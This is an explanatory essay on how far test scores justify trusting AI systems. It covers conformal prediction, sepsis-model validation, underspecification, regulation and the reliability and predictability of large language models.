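The average over patients can hide much larger differences between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the right label for group A and never for group B, the overall rate is exactly 90%, but the sets are useless for group B.

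One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, using its own cases to set its own cut-off. Bellotti and Zhao tried this on a classifier of skin images. With a single cut-off, the sets contained the right diagnosis too rarely in two minority groups. Separate cut-offs brought both groups close to the target but made the sets larger. Dividing the calibration cases among many groups also leaves few in each, and someone has to choose the groups beforehand. A hospital that calibrates separately by age and sex may still have poor coverage for one type of scanner.

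A patient might want a 90% guarantee for their own scan. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can provide this in general without further assumptions about the data. In most hospitals no two patients are exactly alike, so there is no sample of identical patients on which to check the 90% rate.

### Passing a case to a person

A classifier can leave some cases to people. A hospital could accept the classifier's label when the conformal set contains only one label, and ask a radiologist to read the scan when the set contains several or none.

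A 90% overall rate doesn't guarantee that the single labels are right 90% of the time. Suppose 80% of scans get a single label, which is right 88% of the time, and the rest get larger sets, which contain the right label 98% of the time. The overall rate is still 90%. The hospital should therefore measure the error rate on accepted scans separately, using fresh cases and a rule for accepting scans that it has already fixed. If the classifier accepts 8,000 of 10,000 test scans, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points for those 8,000.

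Virani and colleagues consider a good average too weak a reason to believe a particular output. Their classifier looks for training examples similar to the new input, comparing both the raw data and the values inside the network. It then gives one of three verdicts along with its label:

- "I know" means that all the similar examples have the label that the network predicts.
- "I may know" means that they have several labels, including the predicted one.
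- "I don't know" means that there are no similar examples, or that none of them has the predicted label.

The verdicts "I may know" and "I don't know" separate two reasons for doubt. A scan that resembles both tumours and harmless nodules gets "I may know" and may need another test, while a scan that resembles nothing in the training data gets "I don't know" and may come from an unfamiliar machine. The verdicts depend on how similar an example must be to count as a match. An extremely strict standard makes every verdict "I don't know", and an extremely loose one makes every verdict "I may know". The hospital still needs to test how often an "I know" is right.

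Abstaining can make a classifier look better than it is. The FDA imagines two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one app rejects more photos as poor quality. That app may score higher because many of the photos it rejected were hard to classify rather than poor quality. The FDA suggests reporting how many cases an app rejects and recalculating its accuracy with those cases counted as errors. An app that rejects 20% of photos and is right on 95% of the rest would then score 76%.

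### A sepsis model at new hospitals

All these guarantees can fail if the cases a classifier handles in use differ from those it was tested on. One example is a widely used model from Epic, a company that supplies patient-record software to hospitals. The model predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill, and alerts staff when a patient's risk score passes a threshold.

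Epic reported a discrimination score between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on studies at three sites, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found a score of 0.65. Nearly all the variation in those results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in individual evaluations have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

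The model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, so some of this gap may come from whether researchers evaluate every prediction separately or only each patient's highest score. Even so, a hospital that relied on Epic's figure would probably have expected too much of the model.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found much better scores, between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied greatly between institutions, and only a small share of alerts were correct.

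A model with a good discrimination score can still produce many false alerts because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients develop it. A model that alerts staff to 16 of those 20 and to 10% of the other 980 produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about one alert in seven is correct.

Other intensive care models show a similar drop. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reviewed 84 studies and found that discrimination scores were on average 0.037 lower at new hospitals. The score fell by more than 0.05 in almost half the cases, with a largest drop of 0.391, and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The change varies too much for a hospital to subtract a standard amount from the vendor's figure, so the hospital has to test the model on its own patients.

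### Watching for a drop

A local test also goes out of date as patients, equipment and treatments change. Bellotti and Zhao describe how conformal prediction can help detect such changes. If new cases are still exchangeable with the calibration cases, prediction sets designed to contain the right label 90% of the time should still do so. Suppose the hospital checks 200 recent scans and finds the right label in only 160 of the sets, when it expected about 180. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so something has probably changed.

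They also describe a betting method that updates after every case. A program ranks each new case's score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a program that bets on the ranks at fair odds makes no money on average. Starting with £1, it would then have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. Reaching £100 is therefore strong evidence of a change, and the hospital should consider retraining the classifier if that happens.

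These methods need the right answers, which may arrive months later. The hospital can get an earlier warning by counting the labels in each set, because unfamiliar scans tend to produce larger sets. But this won't catch a change that leaves the scans looking the same, such as the closure of the toxic factory in Véliz and colleagues' example. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, so somebody has to find out what changed before deciding whether to retrain the classifier or repair a scanner.

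Staff may not notice a decline in the device's performance on their own. The FDA points out that they are more likely to miss it when a process is highly automated, or when the device makes a long-term prediction and different doctors see the patient later.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a drop in a classifier's performance at a new hospital can depend on chance during training as well as on the hospital. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways.

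In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. All 50 were right on about 75.9% of ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary test scores gave little indication of which classifiers would be most accurate on the pixelated photos.

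The classifiers also disagreed with each other more on unfamiliar photos. A typical pair gave different labels to about 25% of ordinary photos of certain objects, but to 51% of photos of the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The versions performed similarly on the camera types in the training data but differed more on a type none of them had seen. Two versions had almost the same calibration on each familiar type and clearly different calibration on the new one. The test with the new camera used only 287 images, versus 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical check suggested that the smaller sample didn't easily explain the difference.

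Underspecification is a separate problem from a misleading cue, such as the source tag on the horse photos, which makes the wrong model score higher on the test. Here the good and bad models score equally well, so the developer may get either one by chance. A hospital that retrains its classifier on the same data therefore can't assume that the new version will work as well with a new scanner as the old version did.

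It also means a developer may be able to choose a safer model without losing any accuracy on ordinary cases. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the intended use. These can compare results across groups of patients, use deliberately altered data, or change one feature of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. An auditor can run them all without looking inside the model, but needs some idea of what might go wrong to choose which ones to run.

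### Inputs altered to mislead

A random test sample is also a poor guide if someone chooses cases to cause errors. Bellotti and Zhao cite research showing that changing a single pixel can make a neural network mislabel an image.

Suppose one in a million possible small changes to a scan would turn the label "tumour" into "clear". A random test would almost certainly miss such a change, and including it would hardly affect the error rate. But someone with access to the classifier could search until they found one. A conformal guarantee would fail against this attacker too, because cases an attacker has picked aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases.

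The FDA calls this model evasion. It suggests checking inputs strictly and training the model on misleading inputs of this kind, known as adversarial training, but warns that such training can reduce accuracy on ordinary cases. How much the problem matters depends on who gains from an error. Few people have a reason to tamper with a hospital's scans, but spammers try to get past filters every day. The same test score is therefore better evidence for trusting a scan classifier than for trusting a spam filter.

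### What regulators require

In its current draft guidance on medical devices, the US FDA mostly asks for evidence of performance. It says that validation gives evidence that a device "performs predictably and reliably" in the patients it is meant for. It recommends that manufacturers report confidence intervals and break down results by sex, age, race, hospital and equipment. If a doctor will make the final decision, the manufacturer may also need to compare doctors who use the device with doctors who don't. The guidance isn't binding. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

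The draft also calls for a limited kind of understanding. Manufacturers should describe the model and its training in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that a model built from such a description could match the original's test score and still behave differently on a new camera. Manufacturers should also tell users about the training data and the device's known limitations. According to the draft, though, telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it.

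The FDA doesn't ask for an explanation of each output. It says that explanations can increase users' confidence but that badly designed ones can seriously mislead users, and that manufacturers should test their explanations. This advice fits the experimental evidence well.

The rules are looser after a device is sold. The FDA expects manufacturers to watch for declining performance, but it generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in applications for devices similar to ones already on the market. Its final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that manufacturers submit so that the FDA can review changes to a device before they happen.

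The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. An amendment postponed these duties and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the Act applies to many of these products alongside the EU's existing product laws.

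The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure, and the provider must state the accuracy in the system's instructions. The system must also withstand errors and attacks. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists risk management, technical documentation and automatic logging among the other duties.

The Act's duties on transparency and oversight come closer to requiring understanding. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

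A hospital could probably do much of this without knowing how the network reaches its labels. To interpret a score of 0.8, a radiologist needs to know what it means, whether it is calibrated, and for which patients or machines it is unreliable, and good testing can establish all of these. Oversight is harder to achieve because people who can override a system may not do so when they should. In the apartment-pricing experiments, people often failed to correct the model's large errors even when they could see its formula.

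Regulators have made less progress with systems that don't choose from a fixed set of labels. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, evaluate the devices before sale, and monitor them afterwards.

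## Why does a good test score promise less for a large language model?

Hoeffding's inequality works just as well for a language model as for the scan classifier. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort incoming letters among five departments, always with the same instructions and the same version of the model. For this job, the model is in effect a narrow classifier. If the hospital tests the model on randomly chosen letters whose correct departments it knows, it can calculate the margin of error in the same way.

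Most people use language models in a much less controlled way. A general assistant receives whatever its users think of asking, and few of the conditions that made the classifier's test informative still hold:

| What the test relies on | Scan classifier | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A population of cases to sample from | The hospital's own scans | Whatever users choose to ask |
| A right answer for each case | A biopsy or later scan usually settles it | Often several good answers, or none that everyone accepts |
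| A full statement of the task | One sentence | Mostly unwritten |
| The same output for the same input | Normally yes | Often no, and a change of wording can matter too |
| The same model after the test | Yes, if the hospital freezes it | The provider may replace it |
| Errors that leave later cases alone | A wrong label doesn't alter the next scan | An agent's error can alter what it works on next |

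### Users choose the questions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, write an ordinary test score as

$$\sum_x p(x)\,t(x, f(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer to question $x$, $t$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and $p(x)$ is how often the question comes up. For the scan classifier, $p(x)$ depends on which patients fall ill, and buying a better classifier doesn't change it. But people decide what to ask a language model partly by what they think it can do. Its performance in use is therefore

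$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is how often people put question $x$ to this particular model.

This change can make a better model do worse. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model answers all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. Another also gets all the arithmetic right, along with multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. No fixed test could rank the more capable model lower. But suppose users realize the weaker model is only good for arithmetic and ask it nothing else, while they trust the stronger one with all three subjects. If they ask the stronger model equal numbers of each kind of question, it is right two-thirds of the time, while the weaker one is always right.

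Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any such pair of models, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof doesn't show that people behave this way. The stronger model's users also get correct answers on calculus that the other model couldn't have given them, so whether they are worse off depends on how much harm the wrong answers do.

A provider could test a model on a sample of last month's real requests, which would be a much better test than a set of exam questions. However, the mix of requests may change as people try new things with a new version, and an average score over millions of users is a poor guide to how well the model will do one accountant's work.

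### Right answers are hard to write down

Even test designers have trouble specifying what counts as success. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on requests from simulated airline customers, they used only 26 of the 50 tasks, because other researchers had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in the rest. All the agents scored better on the corrected set, so errors in the test had caused some of their earlier failures.

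Some tasks have no correct answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had people and models choose between two offensive posts in a series of content-moderation dilemmas. Depending on the model, its choice matched that of the person who judged the same pair 68.5% to 80.8% of the time. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, since reasonable people could disagree about many of the pairs. But the order of the posts seemed to sway some models, which is a fault regardless of which post is the better choice. Researchers can find some faults this way without a correct answer, but they can't calculate an error rate.

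Users also leave most of their expectations unstated. Someone who asks an assistant to book a cheap flight probably doesn't want three changes of plane, or a copy of their passport in a shared folder, but is unlikely to say so. Rabanser and colleagues checked their airline agents against four additional rules, including verifying the customer's identity and charging the right amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. A check like this finds only problems somebody thought of in advance.

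### The same request, a different result

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off where they could and ran each task five times, but the results still varied, because of small rounding differences in the computers, for example. They scored the consistency of each task as

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

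where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and agents often failed at tasks that they had completed on another run. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

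Random variation makes a single success less informative. A user who has watched an agent process a refund correctly can't assume it would process the identical refund correctly tomorrow. Testing is still possible, since a tester can average over many runs.

Rewording a request can also make a model do worse. An agent should treat a customer's "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. Most of the agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' software tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers only rephrased the instructions. The newest models generally handled rephrasing a little better.

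The model may also change after it is tested. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March 2023 but only 2.4% in June. Because all the numbers were prime, GPT-4 could have switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no without losing any mathematical ability. Still, anyone relying on the March score would have been wrong about how the model performed in June.

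Models can be replaced just as quickly today. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select test questions in the summer of 2026. By the time they ran the test, Google had retired the model and was redirecting requests to a newer one, so they had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out.

### A hundred steps at 99%

When a language model works as an agent, one request may lead to hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 99% per step, an agent would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

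| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Without the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently, a 99% success rate per step is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99% on 100-step tasks. If an agent gets every step wrong in 1% of its tasks and every step right in the others, it succeeds on 99% of steps and 99% of tasks. If each task instead includes exactly one step that the agent can't do, such as reading a scanned table, it still succeeds on 99% of steps but never completes a task.

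Real agents may do better than 37% because their errors cluster in the harder tasks, or because the agents correct some of their mistakes. An agent that corrects nine errors out of ten leaves an error in only one step in a thousand, and completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks.

Agents may also do worse. An agent that opens last year's price list by mistake can carry out every later step correctly and still produce a useless result. Its error creates a distribution shift, because the agent is now in a situation that the tester may never have sampled. Later steps can also be harder than earlier ones, since the agent has more previous work to track. If its chance of success is 99% on each of the first 50 steps and 97% on each of the last 50, it finishes about 13% of the time.

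One remedy is to test whole tasks instead of steps, but long tasks take a lot of work to set up and score, and a test of 100 tasks has a margin of error of almost 14 percentage points.

### Reliable over which requests?

Reliabilists have to decide which cases count when they measure how reliable a process is, and this is much harder for a general assistant than for a scan classifier. Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference-class problem. A single event belongs to many classes, and its probability may differ from one class to another. Hans Reichenbach described the problem in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes.

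Suppose a parent asks an assistant whether a child can take two medicines together. The assistant is right on 97% of all requests, 88% of medical requests, 61% of requests about drug interactions and 90% of requests about these two medicines. All four figures are correct, but whether the parent should believe the answer depends on which one they use.

Measuring reliability over every possible input doesn't help, because almost no machine learning system would be reliable by that measure. Most of the pictures a computer could display are meaningless static, and a classifier with no label for nonsense will mislabel them all. Similarly, most possible strings of text aren't requests.

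Reliability becomes a trivial idea if we judge it over too narrow a range of cases. If only this one request counts, a process is "reliable" whenever it happens to be right. Someone who always adds when asked to multiply will get 2 × 2 right, but adding is not a reliable way to multiply.

One way to choose something in between is to ask what the designers intended. But GPT-3's developers seem to have been surprised by how many tasks it could do, and people could surely be justified in using it for some of the unexpected ones. Designers may also intend a system to do things it does badly. Another option is to include only cases that resemble the training data. This works fairly well for some classifiers, although the data can leave out normal cases, such as the faces of people from under-represented groups. A language model's training data covers so many subjects that this rule hardly narrows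 the range.

A more promising approach is to count only requests that are similar to the present one and have a similar kind of answer. For the parent, this excludes the assistant's excellent record on holiday plans and cover letters. However, it doesn't determine whether to use the 61% or the 90%, and it assumes people can recognise which requests are similar for the model.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that making predictions about many people at once makes the reference class problem easier to manage, but that statistical tools can't settle the probability for a single individual. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that the problem is real, arguing that people construct probabilities instead of discovering one true value for each event. That may explain why the four figures can differ, but the parent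 still has to choose one before deciding what to do.

The question "Is this language model reliable?" usually has no answer until someone names a use, because it doesn't specify which requests to count. It would have an answer if a model were right at least 99.9% of the time in every kind of use, since the model would then be at least that reliable for any mixture of them. It would also have a rough answer for a model that failed at nearly everything, but current models don't fit either description.

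### What people expected in 2024

Users choose their own requests, so a model's performance in use depends heavily on how well they can guess what it will get right. Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, on questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic.

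Most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates, so the researchers looked for pairs that would. When people did generalise, they were fairly systematic. A program trained on their judgements could predict much better than chance which pairs would change people's minds, with a discrimination score of 0.81. It also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one.

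The researchers used this program to estimate how well people's expectations would fit eight models, scoring each expectation as

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1 - y)(1 - b)$$

Here $b$ is the person's belief that the model will be right, $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\alpha$ is the extra weight given to cases where it is wrong. With equal weights, people's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best. For users who would need to be 99% sure before relying on a model ($\alpha = 99$), GPT-4 came last because its successes had made people too confident about questions it would get wrong.

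That last result was close, at 0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best smaller model. It also depends on a program that imitates what people believe after seeing just one answer, whereas real users see many. The experiment is better evidence that people overgeneralise than that stronger models are always worse for cautious users.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared models' errors with what people find difficult. They tested 32 models from three families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They wrote each kind of request in 15 ways and estimated how hard people would expect each question to be.

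Larger and more heavily trained models answered more questions correctly, and their errors were generally more common on questions that people considered harder. But they still failed on some of the easiest questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family answered as many as 60% of the easiest questions correctly. The newer models also declined to answer much less often, and they gave plausible but wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had avoided.

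Participants who judged the models' outputs often accepted these wrong answers as correct, including on questions they knew to be hard. Wrong answers that people accepted were rare only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, whose answers are simple to check. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might have done better.

The models had become more accurate, so the title is misleading if "reliable" means how often a model is right. Zhou and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether ordinary users could predict when a model would fail. An early model that failed at all addition was useless but predictable. A later one could add 50-digit numbers and still fail on "Add 3913 and 92", a simple sum that its users had good reason to trust it with.

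Zhou and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in examples they collected from newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They chose these examples to show that the problem persisted, so the examples don't show how common it was.

### Easy questions in late 2026

For the much more recent *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that should be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in a family differ in details or wording but require the same skill. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

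To measure consistency, they calculated the chance that four randomly chosen runs would all be correct. If $c$ of the six runs are correct, this is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, a try picked at random from the six has an 83% chance of being correct, but four picked at random have only a 5 in 15 chance, or 33%, of all being correct. The strictest score multiplies this four-try chance across a family of four questions, so it requires all 16 answers to be correct.

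The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get all 16 answers right, they averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Each model could answer at least one question in almost every family of questions, so the models rarely lacked the basic skill altogether.

These results also show that errors are not always independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If each try had been independent, it would have been right 16 times in a row only 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were mostly on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

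But those questions were hard to identify from results on similar ones, because failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the 12 best models, most of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers. This is a serious problem for measuring reliability over similar requests, because a person would put all four questions in the same class, yet success on three of them would be a poor guide to the fourth.

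The test is harder than everyday use because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often a model fails on ordinary requests. Even people answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools, although the researchers had already removed those that more than one of four people missed. Nobody asked the same people to answer all the variants four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

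Building the exam showed how hard it is to specify right answers. After checking that people could solve the questions, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families because of problems such as ambiguity, incorrect answers or variants that changed the task.

Since 2024, failures on easy tasks have partly shifted to tasks that involve images. GPT-6.2 Astra got 98.3% on mathematical and symbolic families under the strictest scoring, and about three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading images. Longer reasoning helped far more with text than with images. With it, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

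Human intuition about difficulty is a poor guide to these weaknesses. People found the visual questions easiest and the mathematical ones among the hardest, while the order was reversed for the models. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The questions were written to make models fail, which may have exaggerated this contrast.

Other research finds a closer match between what is hard for people and what is hard for models within a single kind of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and models on 160 questions about finding the best explanation for something, and their accuracy correlated at 0.67. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found weaker correlations, from 0.30 to 0.47, when small reasoning models and people tried to understand deliberately confusing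 code. Small models not trained for reasoning showed almost no correlation with people. So a person may have some idea which of two logic puzzles is harder for a model, but little idea whether a logic puzzle is harder for it than counting mugs.

### Does higher reliability shrink the problem?

All this may matter less as models improve. If an assistant is wrong once in a thousand requests, its users hardly need to know which request it will be. Progress has been fast. On the strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 49.7% and Fable 5.2 got 73.7%. Consistency also has to improve eventually, because a model that is always right can't vary between success and failure. On Rabanser and colleagues' consistency scale, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on each task would score 0.96.

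The reply is convincing for short tasks where errors do little harm. Someone who wants dinner ideas gains a lot from a model that is right 98% of the time instead of 80%, and loses little by not knowing which answers are wrong.

A good test score is weaker evidence of reliability when people respond to better models by giving them longer tasks. If errors per step fall tenfold and tasks become ten times longer, the success rate stays about the same. People also tend to watch a system less closely when it rarely fails, so they may miss more of the remaining errors.

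Better accuracy hasn't brought equal gains in dependability so far. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released in the 24 months up to mid-2026 on a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability. The score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on a broader set of assistant tasks, while accuracy rose much faster. They used only two sets of tasks and one agent design for each, so other agents may have improved more.

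Even a perfect test score doesn't show that a model is reliable. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected the errors in existing tests and looked for the hardest one on which a model scored 100%. This is a sensible way to look for tasks on which a model can be trusted, but the corrected tests had between 100 and 274 questions, and even a perfect score on 274 is consistent with a true error rate of about 1%.

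That may be good enough for homework, but some uses need much higher reliability. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around one failure per 100 million hours of operation, and argues that AI components can't currently guarantee this by themselves. An engineer of driver-assistance systems interviewed by Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, works to the same target. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. That is 34,000 years for one copy of the system, or more than three years for 10,000 copies running day and night, and the test would have to start again if the developer updated the model.

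## How well can a language model's success on a given request be forecast?

A parent who asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together needs to know how likely the answer is to be right, and the assistant's average success rate is a poor guide to that. Researchers have tried to forecast success on individual requests using the text of the request, the reasoning the model generates before it answers, and its stated confidence.

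### Scoring what a question demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) start by scoring the request on 18 rubrics they wrote, each for one thing that can make a question hard. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person. Scores run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might score 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

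GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks (standard test sets). Five people scored a sample of the questions and settled on a consensus. GPT-4o's scores averaged 0.86 on an index of agreement with that consensus, where 0.7 usually counts as good.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each model and each rubric, they estimated the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, and called that level the model's ability. They used only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that other difficulties would interfere less.

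Unlike an average score, an ability estimate doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. One of Meta's Llama models averaged 62% on questions measuring knowledge of natural science. If a tester repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3.

Here is how one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, compares with a typical question from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems:

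| | Quantitative reasoning | Logical reasoning | Inductive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Question's demand | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The model's abilities are far above the demands of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so it should usually succeed, and it got 90.5% of them right. It got only 13.3% right on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, where typical questions have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5. We can also compare abilities with demands to predict how a change in ability would affect the score. The model's GSM8K score should hardly change if its quantitative ability fell to 3, but should drop sharply if it fell to 1.

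### Forecasts on unfamiliar tasks

For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each model rather than using the ability profile. Each assessor is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It takes a question's 18 demand levels and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability of success.

They compared it with two assessors that are harder to interpret. One used a numerical summary of the words in each question. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which they trained further to predict success directly from the text. They tested all three on familiar tasks, on tasks they had left out of training, and on whole benchmarks they had left out.

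The preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gives averages for the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Each cell shows discrimination, followed in brackets by calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and actual success rates, so lower is better.

| Assessor based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
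| Demand levels | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Summary of words | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Further-trained Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the Llama assessor separated successes from failures as well as the assessor based on demand levels. But the Llama assessor took 300 hours to train on a specialised chip for each model, while the demand-based one took four seconds on a laptop processor once GPT-4o had scored the questions. On new benchmarks, the word-based assessor did slightly worse than guessing, probably because it had learned which words went with easy benchmarks.

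A discrimination score of about 0.75 can help a firm decide which answers to check first, but many failures will still have had a high forecast probability of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same demand levels to estimate risk before a model generates an answer.

Reasoning models were harder to forecast on new benchmarks. The forecasting score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions that the best models fail. The shortage has probably worsened, since o1 already got 84% of the questions right and the models of late 2026 are much stronger.

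Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks. This figure looks like the two models' discrimination scores on familiar tasks (0.882 and 0.870), which measure how well the predictions separate successes from failures, not how often they are correct.

The scales also can't distinguish between questions with the same demands. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models often failed just one of four closely related questions. The rubrics would probably score all four about the same, so the assessor would make nearly the same forecast for each.

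### Explanation or only prediction?

Zhou and colleagues say, reasonably, that their method explains a model's failures as well as predicting them. The same small DeepSeek model scored lower on GPQA, a benchmark of science questions, than on the easy version of OlymMATH (59.1% versus 61.8%), although GPQA demands less reasoning. The demand levels suggest that this is because GPQA also requires a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science. Someone who knows this can predict that the model will do better on questions with similar reasoning and less science. This counts as understanding in the sense of being able to answer questions about new cases.

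Attributing a model's failure to a lack of ability gives only a shallow understanding of it, however, because an ability is a summary of past results. If we say that a model failed for lack of logical ability, we mean that it usually fails when questions require that much logic. This doesn't identify anything inside the model, though it isn't circular, since the ability can be estimated from other questions. We may also pick the wrong ability, because questions that demand more of one ability often demand more of others. In this set of questions, the demand for learning and abstraction was strongly correlated with the demands for critical thinking and logical reasoning.

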